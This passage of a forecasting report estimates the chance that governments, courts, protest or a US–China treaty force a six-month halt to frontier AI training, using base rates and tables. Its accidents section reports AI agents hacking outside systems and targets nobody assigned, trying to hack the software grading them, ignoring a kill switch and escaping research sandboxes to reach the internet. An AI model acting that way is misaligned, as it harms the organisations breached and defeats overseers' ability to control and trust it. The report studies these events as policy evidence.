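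Protest could matter more by influencing Congress than through strikes and blockades. The chance that an act of Congress causes a national halt by the end of 2029 is about 0.9%, assuming a 1% chance that Congress passes a pause in the first months after Trump leaves office. If protesters raised that 1% to 2%, the 0.9% would rise to about 1.3%. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is about three times the combined probability of a halt from strikes and blockades, but it should be counted in the estimate for legislation.

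## Could other governments or a treaty stop training?

Outside the United States, only the Chinese government could stop a leading developer with a direct order. The European Union and the United Kingdom can keep a model off their markets, but the leading companies do most of their training elsewhere. A treaty could bind every developer, and researchers have described in detail how one might work. But so far the United States and China have agreed to little more than talking and warning each other about accidents.

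### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

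Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. It therefore doesn't stop a company from training a model it never means to offer in Europe.

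Developers of models intended for Europe have to assess risks during training, because the European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they promise to go ahead with development only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable. If the Commission disagreed with a company's judgment, the company could keep the model out of Europe and go on training. OpenAI made a similar choice when it left Italy in 2023. The chance that the EU forces a six-month halt seems to be below 0.01% a year.

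European governments have more power over future chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands already restricts their export. Cutting off the supply of these machines would slow the growth of clusters but leave existing ones running.

### China

Chinese rules on generative AI also focus on release. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many AI services to the public. The rules exempt development that has not reached the public. But the government has shown that it can close a digital business without waiting for a detailed law.

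In May 2021 China's cabinet announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised chips. Within weeks, provincial governments ordered mines to close and power companies cut them off. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining capacity fell from more than 40% to almost nothing by July. By January 2022 the share was back to about a fifth, because some miners had restarted in secret. Frontier training clusters would be harder to hide, since there are few of them and each needs far more power in one place.

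China has also stopped parts of other digital businesses for more than six months. Regulators froze approvals for new video games for about nine months in 2018 and about eight months from July 2021, and they barred the ride-hailing company Didi from signing up new users for 18 months. Existing games and Didi's existing customers were unaffected.

China's government has strong reasons not to stop AI training. It wants to catch up with the United States, and by May 2026 it had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. It also wants to depend less on American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they want to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that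 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The four stops since 2018 (two game freezes, Bitcoin and Didi) can give a rough rate. If China had about 15 comparable kinds of digital business over those nine years, the rate is 4 in 135, or about 3% a year for each kind. AI's strategic importance probably makes a stop at least ten times less likely. That leaves about a 0.3% chance a year (plausible range 0.05% to 1%) of a forced halt at one leading Chinese developer, which adds up to about 0.2% by the end of 2027, 0.5% by the end of 2028, 0.8% by the end of 2029 and 1.1% by the end of 2030. The chance of a halt at every Chinese frontier developer might be a third of that. Some halts would stay secret, so the chance of a halt that outsiders could confirm is lower.

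### The United Kingdom

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could soon build its own successors without human involvement. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and the government's AI Security Institute had briefed him on the risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the institute said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. Burnham also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

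He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits. A company could meet all four without stopping a training run. The G20 also works by consensus and its declarations do not bind members, so even a stronger compact would need national laws to enforce it.

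At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Britain still has no such law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Britain has jurisdiction over one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. In an emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under a 2004 law, but these lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again. Google could also continue the work with its staff in California. A British order would therefore damage DeepMind but might not stop Google's training, and the chance that Britain forces a halt is about as small as the chance that the EU does.

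### How a treaty would work

Barnett, Scher and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would control its executive council and bring in others over time.

Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

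To enforce the limits, governments would first have to locate existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small cluster could not quickly produce a banned model.

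Inspectors inside the monitored data centres would then check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this checking, but nobody has yet built any that rival states would trust.

The draft would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about two years. Members would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect banned research. If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its projects by other means.

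These measures are meant to last for decades, and a six-month halt could work without many of them. A threefold annual improvement in efficiency reduces the computing needed by only about 40% in six months, so limits on research would matter little. Small hidden clusters would also matter little, because they could not complete a frontier training run in that time. Governments would mainly need to agree on a list of the largest data centres and let each other's inspectors in. If inspectors could not tell training from ordinary use, the owners could switch the chips off, though that would also shut down the products running on them.

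### Is the option disappearing?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may no longer be able to restrain AI by the time they want to. He lists 15 ways this could happen, from chip smuggling to the political influence of AI companies, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three of those five involve creating or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, including one that can automate AI research.

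His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The trained model's weights fit on ordinary storage, and no known method can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. More efficient training methods would cause a similar problem. Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains between threefold and sixtyfold. At the upper end, the computation needed to train a given model could fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations in about seven months.

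Barnett also doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return before passing it. He therefore wants governments to act now, even if they don't yet want a halt, by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, developing monitoring methods and talking to rivals.

Waiting can also make a halt easier. A dangerous new model may frighten governments into cooperating. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos helped revive US–China talks in 2026, even though the company had withheld the model from the public. Monitoring methods may improve, and the largest training sites are becoming bigger and easier to spot. Barnett's argument is strongest for long bans on dangerous abilities, because a small hidden cluster might eventually reproduce them. A six-month halt at the frontier requires control of only the large sites, so it should stay technically possible for longer.

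Other critics reject the goal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society dependent on controls that may fail. They prefer to strengthen society's defences. The MIRI researchers accept that their monitoring system could help authoritarians, but think that a company or government with superintelligence would be more dangerous. The two sides disagree about whether defences could cope with the most capable systems, and experience with weaker models can't settle that.

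### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI risk since a summit near San Francisco in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the discussion to export controls, according to Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that China tends to see American proposals for limits as a trap. In November 2024, however, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

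Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to launch an AI dialogue. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, during trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two countries announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

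The channel still needs basic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which incidents to pass on. By 17 November, neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

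Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its chip controls, and China had threatened to retaliate.

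The US and China scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said he expected it to cover testing models before release and keeping humans in charge, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither would limit training. Even the more ambitious agenda that the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) concerns what developers must do before they release a system. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

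China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Sam Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, but a briefing has no legal force. The Council could order a worldwide halt with a single binding resolution. It used one in 2004 to order every country to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so the Council could only impose a halt that both had accepted.

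### How long agreement takes

Arms-control treaties give a rough idea of how quickly rivals can move from talks to binding limits. The dates below are widely documented, though historians could count a different meeting as the start of some talks.

| Treaty | Formal talks or first draft | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 60 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 55 |
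| SALT I agreements on missiles | November 1969 | October 1972 | 35 |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | November 1981 | June 1988 | 79 |
| START I on long-range weapons | June 1982 | December 1994 | 150 |
| New START | May 2009 | February 2011 | 21 |

The six treaties took a median of just under five years. A worldwide halt would have to begin by about 1 July 2029, about 33 months after the first session of the US–China dialogue. Only New START was finished that quickly, and its negotiators could build on the inspection rules of START I. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections, but START I took the longest of the six.

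Governments can stop much sooner if they don't wait for a treaty. On 22 August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the opening of talks on 31 October, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped. The moratorium lasted 34 months without a treaty or inspectors, even though France carried out its first test in February 1960. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later.

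Training would be harder to stop in this way. Other countries could detect most large nuclear tests from a distance, but a data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Eisenhower also controlled the American weapons programme. A US president who wanted to match a Chinese halt would have to persuade private companies to pause, which would make the pause voluntary, or find a legal power to bind them.

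### If others keep training

The most effective argument against a national halt is probably that a rival would keep training. The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a halt must be global, but opponents see the same risk as a reason for the United States not to halt at all. China also has a reason to refuse a global halt, because it would preserve the American lead.

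The argument that a halt would let China move ahead is weaker if the halt lasts only six months. American companies could keep installing chips during the halt and restart with larger clusters, while export controls continued to limit Chinese companies. Chinese developers also learn partly from the outputs of American models, so they might slow down if no new American models appeared. But a politician can't be sure that a halt will end on time, and will take the blame if China moves ahead. An American law could reduce that risk by taking effect only once China had stopped, but it would give China a veto over the halt.

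A worldwide halt would need three things to happen in order.

| Judgment | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and Chinese governments both want a mutual halt in time | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| They bind all the leading countries' developers by 1 July 2029 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| The halt lasts six months | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Worldwide halt by the end of 2029 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The first figure is low because Trump opposes limits and his successor will have less than six months to act. The second allows for a quick arrangement like the one in 1958. The third reflects how easily either side could resume training if it suspected cheating. The result could realistically range from 0.05% to 1%. The central estimate is about 0.02% by the end of 2027, 0.1% by the end of 2028 and 0.4% by the end of 2030. Manifold's small market on a moratorium, which has looser terms, implies a much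 higher 8% by the end of 2029.

The 0.9% estimate that Congress will halt training nationally by the end of 2029 already takes the fear of China into account. If China had credibly committed to stop, the chance that Congress passes a pause in the first months after Trump leaves office might be 3% instead of 1%, which would raise the estimate to about 1.7%. Such a commitment is so unlikely by then that it hardly changes the forecast.

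## Do accidents and company pauses make a forced halt more likely?

A serious AI accident would make it easier for presidents, legislators and judges to stop training. In 2026, AI agents from at least two leading developers broke into outside systems, but no government ordered them to stop training. The companies paused some training themselves, each time for much less than six months, and their leaders then called for limits that could last longer.

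### The accidents of 2026

In the worst known incident, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the software grading their performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In another case, staff had to stop an OpenAI agent by hand after it did not respond to a "kill switch", according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware).

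Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a Euronews report that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had also hacked government websites in the United States and Australia. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

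Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th. The table lists the main official steps taken in the following 90 days, some of which also had other causes.

| Step | Date | Days after disclosure | Effect on training by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill to halt training | 23 September | 69 | None; not passed |
| US–China channel for reporting AI incidents | 25 September | 71 | None |
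| Florida's request for limits on new OpenAI models | 28 September | 74 | None known |
| White House accord | 29 September | 75 | None; voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | 80 | None; recommendations due in February |
| Eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI | 14 October | 90 | None known |

Anthropic's incidents drew a milder response than OpenAI's. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, and the new task force told Anthropic to clean up after the agents that had filled in visa forms. On day 123, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

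All six steps in the table came after METR and others published their investigations in late August and after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Officials seem to have reacted more to experts explaining why the attack was alarming than to the attack itself. They did a lot in three weeks, which suggests growing pressure, but almost none of what they did was aimed at training.

None of these incidents was a serious accident by the base rate's definition, which requires deaths or very large damage, so they are only weak evidence about the estimate that 10% of serious accidents lead to a six-month stop. Even if the whole summer counted as one serious accident, the lack of a halt would be only about 1.3 times as likely if the true figure were 3% as it would be if the figure were 25%.

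### Why Fable drew an order and Hugging Face did not

The government was much harsher in June, when it took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of use over a weakness that had not led to any known attack. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders objected that the model was not uniquely dangerous.

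One likely reason for the difference is that Fable was on public sale, so officials could remove the danger by taking it off the market. The Hugging Face agents were inside OpenAI, which could shut them down itself. Cooperation probably mattered too. A White House official described the June order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", whereas OpenAI contained its agents and then paused some training. Two cases are too few to show which reason mattered more. If it was cooperation, a developer that pauses quickly after an accident has a good chance of avoiding an order.

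### What a worse accident would do

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their influence on policy depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, usually for a short time.

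Accidents have helped pass laws that had already been proposed. In 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had a drug bill before Congress that had grown out of hearings on high prices. On 15 July, the Washington Post reported that a federal reviewer had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, off the US market. President John F. Kennedy signed a rewritten version of the bill 87 days later, and companies have since had to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it. Similarly, Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989, and it passed a law within 17 months of the spill.

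A deadly AI accident would therefore probably help whichever proposals already existed. Most would require testing, audits or incident reports, and only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop training outright. A president could act faster, as Barack Obama's administration did after the drilling disaster, but would have to rely on laws poorly suited to AI training.

A halt is more likely after an accident that exposes a flaw in how developers train their models than after one that stopping training would not fix. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the swarm were still running in a developer's data centre, the obvious response would be to shut the data centre down. If it had spread to millions of other machines,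 stopping training would not remove it, and the government might want the developers' best models to help fight it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres.

### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

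| Pause | Length | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and the need for stronger controls |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days, to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
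| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, and outside hacking tests | Breaches during testing |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks, to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Stronger security and alignment |
| Anthropic, new rule | 14 days after training each frontier model | Use of that model in research on more capable ones | To slow recursive self-improvement |

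None of the four pauses is known to have lasted six months. Only Anthropic's delay is known to be under way on 4 December. It would have to continue until May 2027 to reach six months, and it would still be voluntary.

Before ending its September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training after deciding for itself that it was safe to continue. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, and on 22 October they said they had not verified the company's fixes.

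Outsiders know even less about Anthropic's delay. The company says it has used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities and to start moving over 100 employees into safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the delay also appears in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

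Anthropic has been more willing to delay releases. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Even that delay lasted less than six months, and it did not stop training.

### What Amodei proposes

In June, Anthropic had already raised the idea of a pause, provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on each other. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less.

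In his September essay, Amodei asks for something milder. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposes to put independent evaluators inside each company, coordinate the pace of development among democratic countries, and then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He adds that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

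Trump and China both rejected the proposal. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to set two limits on the speed of AI development. The first is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend significantly, before a company may use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. The second would either cap the computing power a company uses to increase capabilities, or ban companies from training and deploying models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the ban, according to UA.News.

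### What Altman and Brockman propose

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want evolving limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence can be. They also want developers to show their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

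OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Perplexity may also miss some important improvements, since reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

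Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping it would be risky and difficult, and might require something like global surveillance. But they also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities. The 2026 proposal sets no numerical threshold and assigns no government body to enforce one.

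### Would these limits stop training?

Training could continue throughout Amodei's waiting period, so it would not be a forced halt. Engineers could not use the newest model to help build its successor, but they could still train that successor with help from an older model. If a company finished a frontier model every four months, a 90-day wait would keep each new model out of this research for three of those four months without interrupting any training run. The proposed wait is only two to three months long, but training could continue even if it were extended beyond six.

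The ban on training above a capability level could go further. Like a slow licence, it would amount to a forced halt if the regulator set the threshold at today's frontier and a developer took more than six months to show that its safeguards were adequate. The halt would be national if no American competitor could show this either. If the threshold were well above today's frontier, developers could keep training models up to that level.

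A bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately is much narrower. Under the draft, which leaked in October, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could seek to block a model's release. It would have to persuade a federal judge, and the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The draft would therefore make even sudden orders against releases harder to issue. Anthropic later promised to revise how the bill treats state law. Amodei asks for much more in his second essay, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay names no sponsor and cites no bill text.

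### A substitute for compulsion, or a rehearsal?

Officials have less reason to order a pause when companies pause on request or on their own. OpenAI's September pause, for example, weakened the Florida attorney general's case for an emergency order.

But pauses also weaken the argument that stopping is impossible. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its most capable models and restarted it 11 days later, so a legislator can now ask why it could not stop for longer. The companies are asking for common rules because their rivals need not wait when they pause. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. It also argues that more cautious developers will be at a disadvantage without shared standards, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of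 them in the month Anthropic postponed its pretraining run, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a politically slanted source.

A voluntary pause can also make it easier for officials to order a halt. When Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing self-driving cars on the state's roads in 2018, the company had already stopped testing after a fatal crash. After an AI accident, officials might likewise find it easier to forbid a developer to restart training than to make it stop.

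Voluntary pauses before a serious accident probably make a forced halt slightly less likely, because they relieve pressure on officials. After an accident, they could make a forced halt more likely, particularly if the public thought a company had restarted too early. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. If so, outsiders will have trouble judging whether a company is ready to resume, and a government that distrusts the company will have more reason to decide for itself.

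### The money at stake

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. At that valuation, a halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost shareholders almost $100 billion. Many ordinary savers would share the loss, because funds that track the MSCI indexes now have to hold the shares. A politician considering a halt would have to weigh those losses against a danger that might never occur.

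Anthropic's shares rose by about 10% to $101.10 on the day Amodei announced the delay, compared with a listing price of $83, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). But the rise is poor evidence of how investors view a six-week pause, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. It is no evidence of how they would view a six-month pause.

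Anthropic has a 14-day rule, but Amodei wants Congress to set a period of 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, companies will keep their own pauses short, and a government that wants a long pause will have to force it.

### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

A company can pause on its own without breaking competition law. A pact between rivals to delay new models is legally riskier because it would restrict competition, and the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that do so unreasonably.

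Good motives are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back anti-pollution equipment, and they settled. A pact to improve safety might get more sympathy than one to delay cleaner cars, but a company's lawyers could not guarantee it. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

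American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a new rule, so developers that want a joint pause have a legal reason to ask for a compulsory one. They could also ask the president to sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. A pause under such an agreement would not count as a forced halt.

In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says he wants companies to set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", because laws take time. If antitrust law blocks those standards, he and others may put more effort into regulation.

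### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks has accused it of this since 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, objected to Amodei's latest essay on similar grounds and asked who would supervise the regulator. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

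The leaked bill gives the critics some support, since Anthropic was privately promoting weaker rules than Amodei later asked for in public. But a company trying only to protect its position would be very unlikely to ask for a regulator that could ban its next model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

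The charge makes a forced halt less likely whether or not it is true, because it gives Republicans a reason to oppose a licensing law that they might otherwise accept after an accident. If it is true, the industry will also try to write rules that the largest developers can satisfy without stopping, which makes a halt less likely still.

### How much accidents add

The estimate still requires the chance of a serious accident in a given year. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about a 16% chance that AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031, or roughly 3.5% a year. Smaller disasters can also count as serious accidents, but only if they appear to result from how a developer built its system, which excludes most misuse. The panel answered before the Hugging Face attack. A central guess is therefore 6% a year, with a plausible range of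 2% to 20%.

If 10% of such accidents led to a six-month halt at one or more leading developers, and 3% led to a national halt, the annual hazard rates would be 0.6% and 0.18%, respectively.

| By the end of | One-company halt after an accident | National halt after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2028 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 2029 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2030 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The one-company rate is plausibly between 0.1% and 3% a year. Company pauses could raise or lower it, so the central estimate doesn't adjust for them. Nearly all of these halts would come through a presidential order, a law or a court ruling, so most of them are also counted in the estimates for those routes.

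## What probability follows for each year?

The chance that outside force stops at least one leading developer's frontier training for six months or more is about 5% by the end of 2029 and 8% by the end of 2030. The chance of a national halt by the end of 2029 is about 1.5%, and of a worldwide halt about 0.2%. Every input to these estimates is a judgment, often based on thin evidence.

### A constant rate

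The simplest forecast keeps the annual hazard rate *h* constant. With *m* months left in which a qualifying halt can begin, the probability is

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^(*m*/12)

A reasonable starting rate is 2% a year, between the 1.1% estimated from history (0.5% without an accident and 0.6% after one) and the 3.3% implied by Manifold's small market on an international moratorium. The probability for 2026 is zero because no halt had begun by July. For later years, the formula gives about 1% by the end of 2027, 3% by the end of 2028, 5% by the end of 2029 and 7% by the end of 2030, based on about 7, 19, 31 and 43 months left.

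But a constant rate treats 2027, with Donald Trump in office and opposed to limits, the same as 2030, when someone else will be president. It also doesn't show which institution would act.

### A chain for each route

A halt by any route needs a trigger, an order or law in response, wording that covers all of a leading developer's frontier training, and six months without a successful appeal or settlement. Multiplying the probabilities of these four conditions, each given the ones before it, gives the route's hazard rate.

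| Route | Triggers per year | Order or law follows | It stops all frontier training | The stop lasts six months | Hazard rate, per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, to January 2029 | 4 alarms about a developer's models | 25% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% | One order in 2026, lifted after 18 days |
| Congress, to January 2029 | 0.06 serious accidents | 40% | 10% | 85% | 0.2% | The votes needed to override a veto; the slow start of new agencies |
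| Courts | 1 request to stop training | 2% | 100% | 15% | 0.3% | Two refusals of narrower requests |
| Protest | 0.2 large strikes or blockades | Not needed | 5% | 5% | 0.05% | No training run stopped since 2023 |
| China | 0.1 crackdowns on AI companies | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.3% | Stops of Bitcoin mining, video games and Didi |

Three smaller sources of risk don't fit the table. State laws add about 0.1 percentage points a year, and the European Union and Britain together add about 0.02. A possible agreement between the United States and China adds 0.2 points in total by the end of 2029.

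Fear of losing the lead to a rival could shorten a national halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this risk with an assumed six-month gap between leader and follower. In its baseline, a leader that pauses alone can wait 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That result depends heavily on the assumed gap, but it suggests a six-month halt could end before the leader lost its lead. After two years of a mutual pause, the time a rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under six, so long halts are harder to sustain than short ones.

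### The president, worked through

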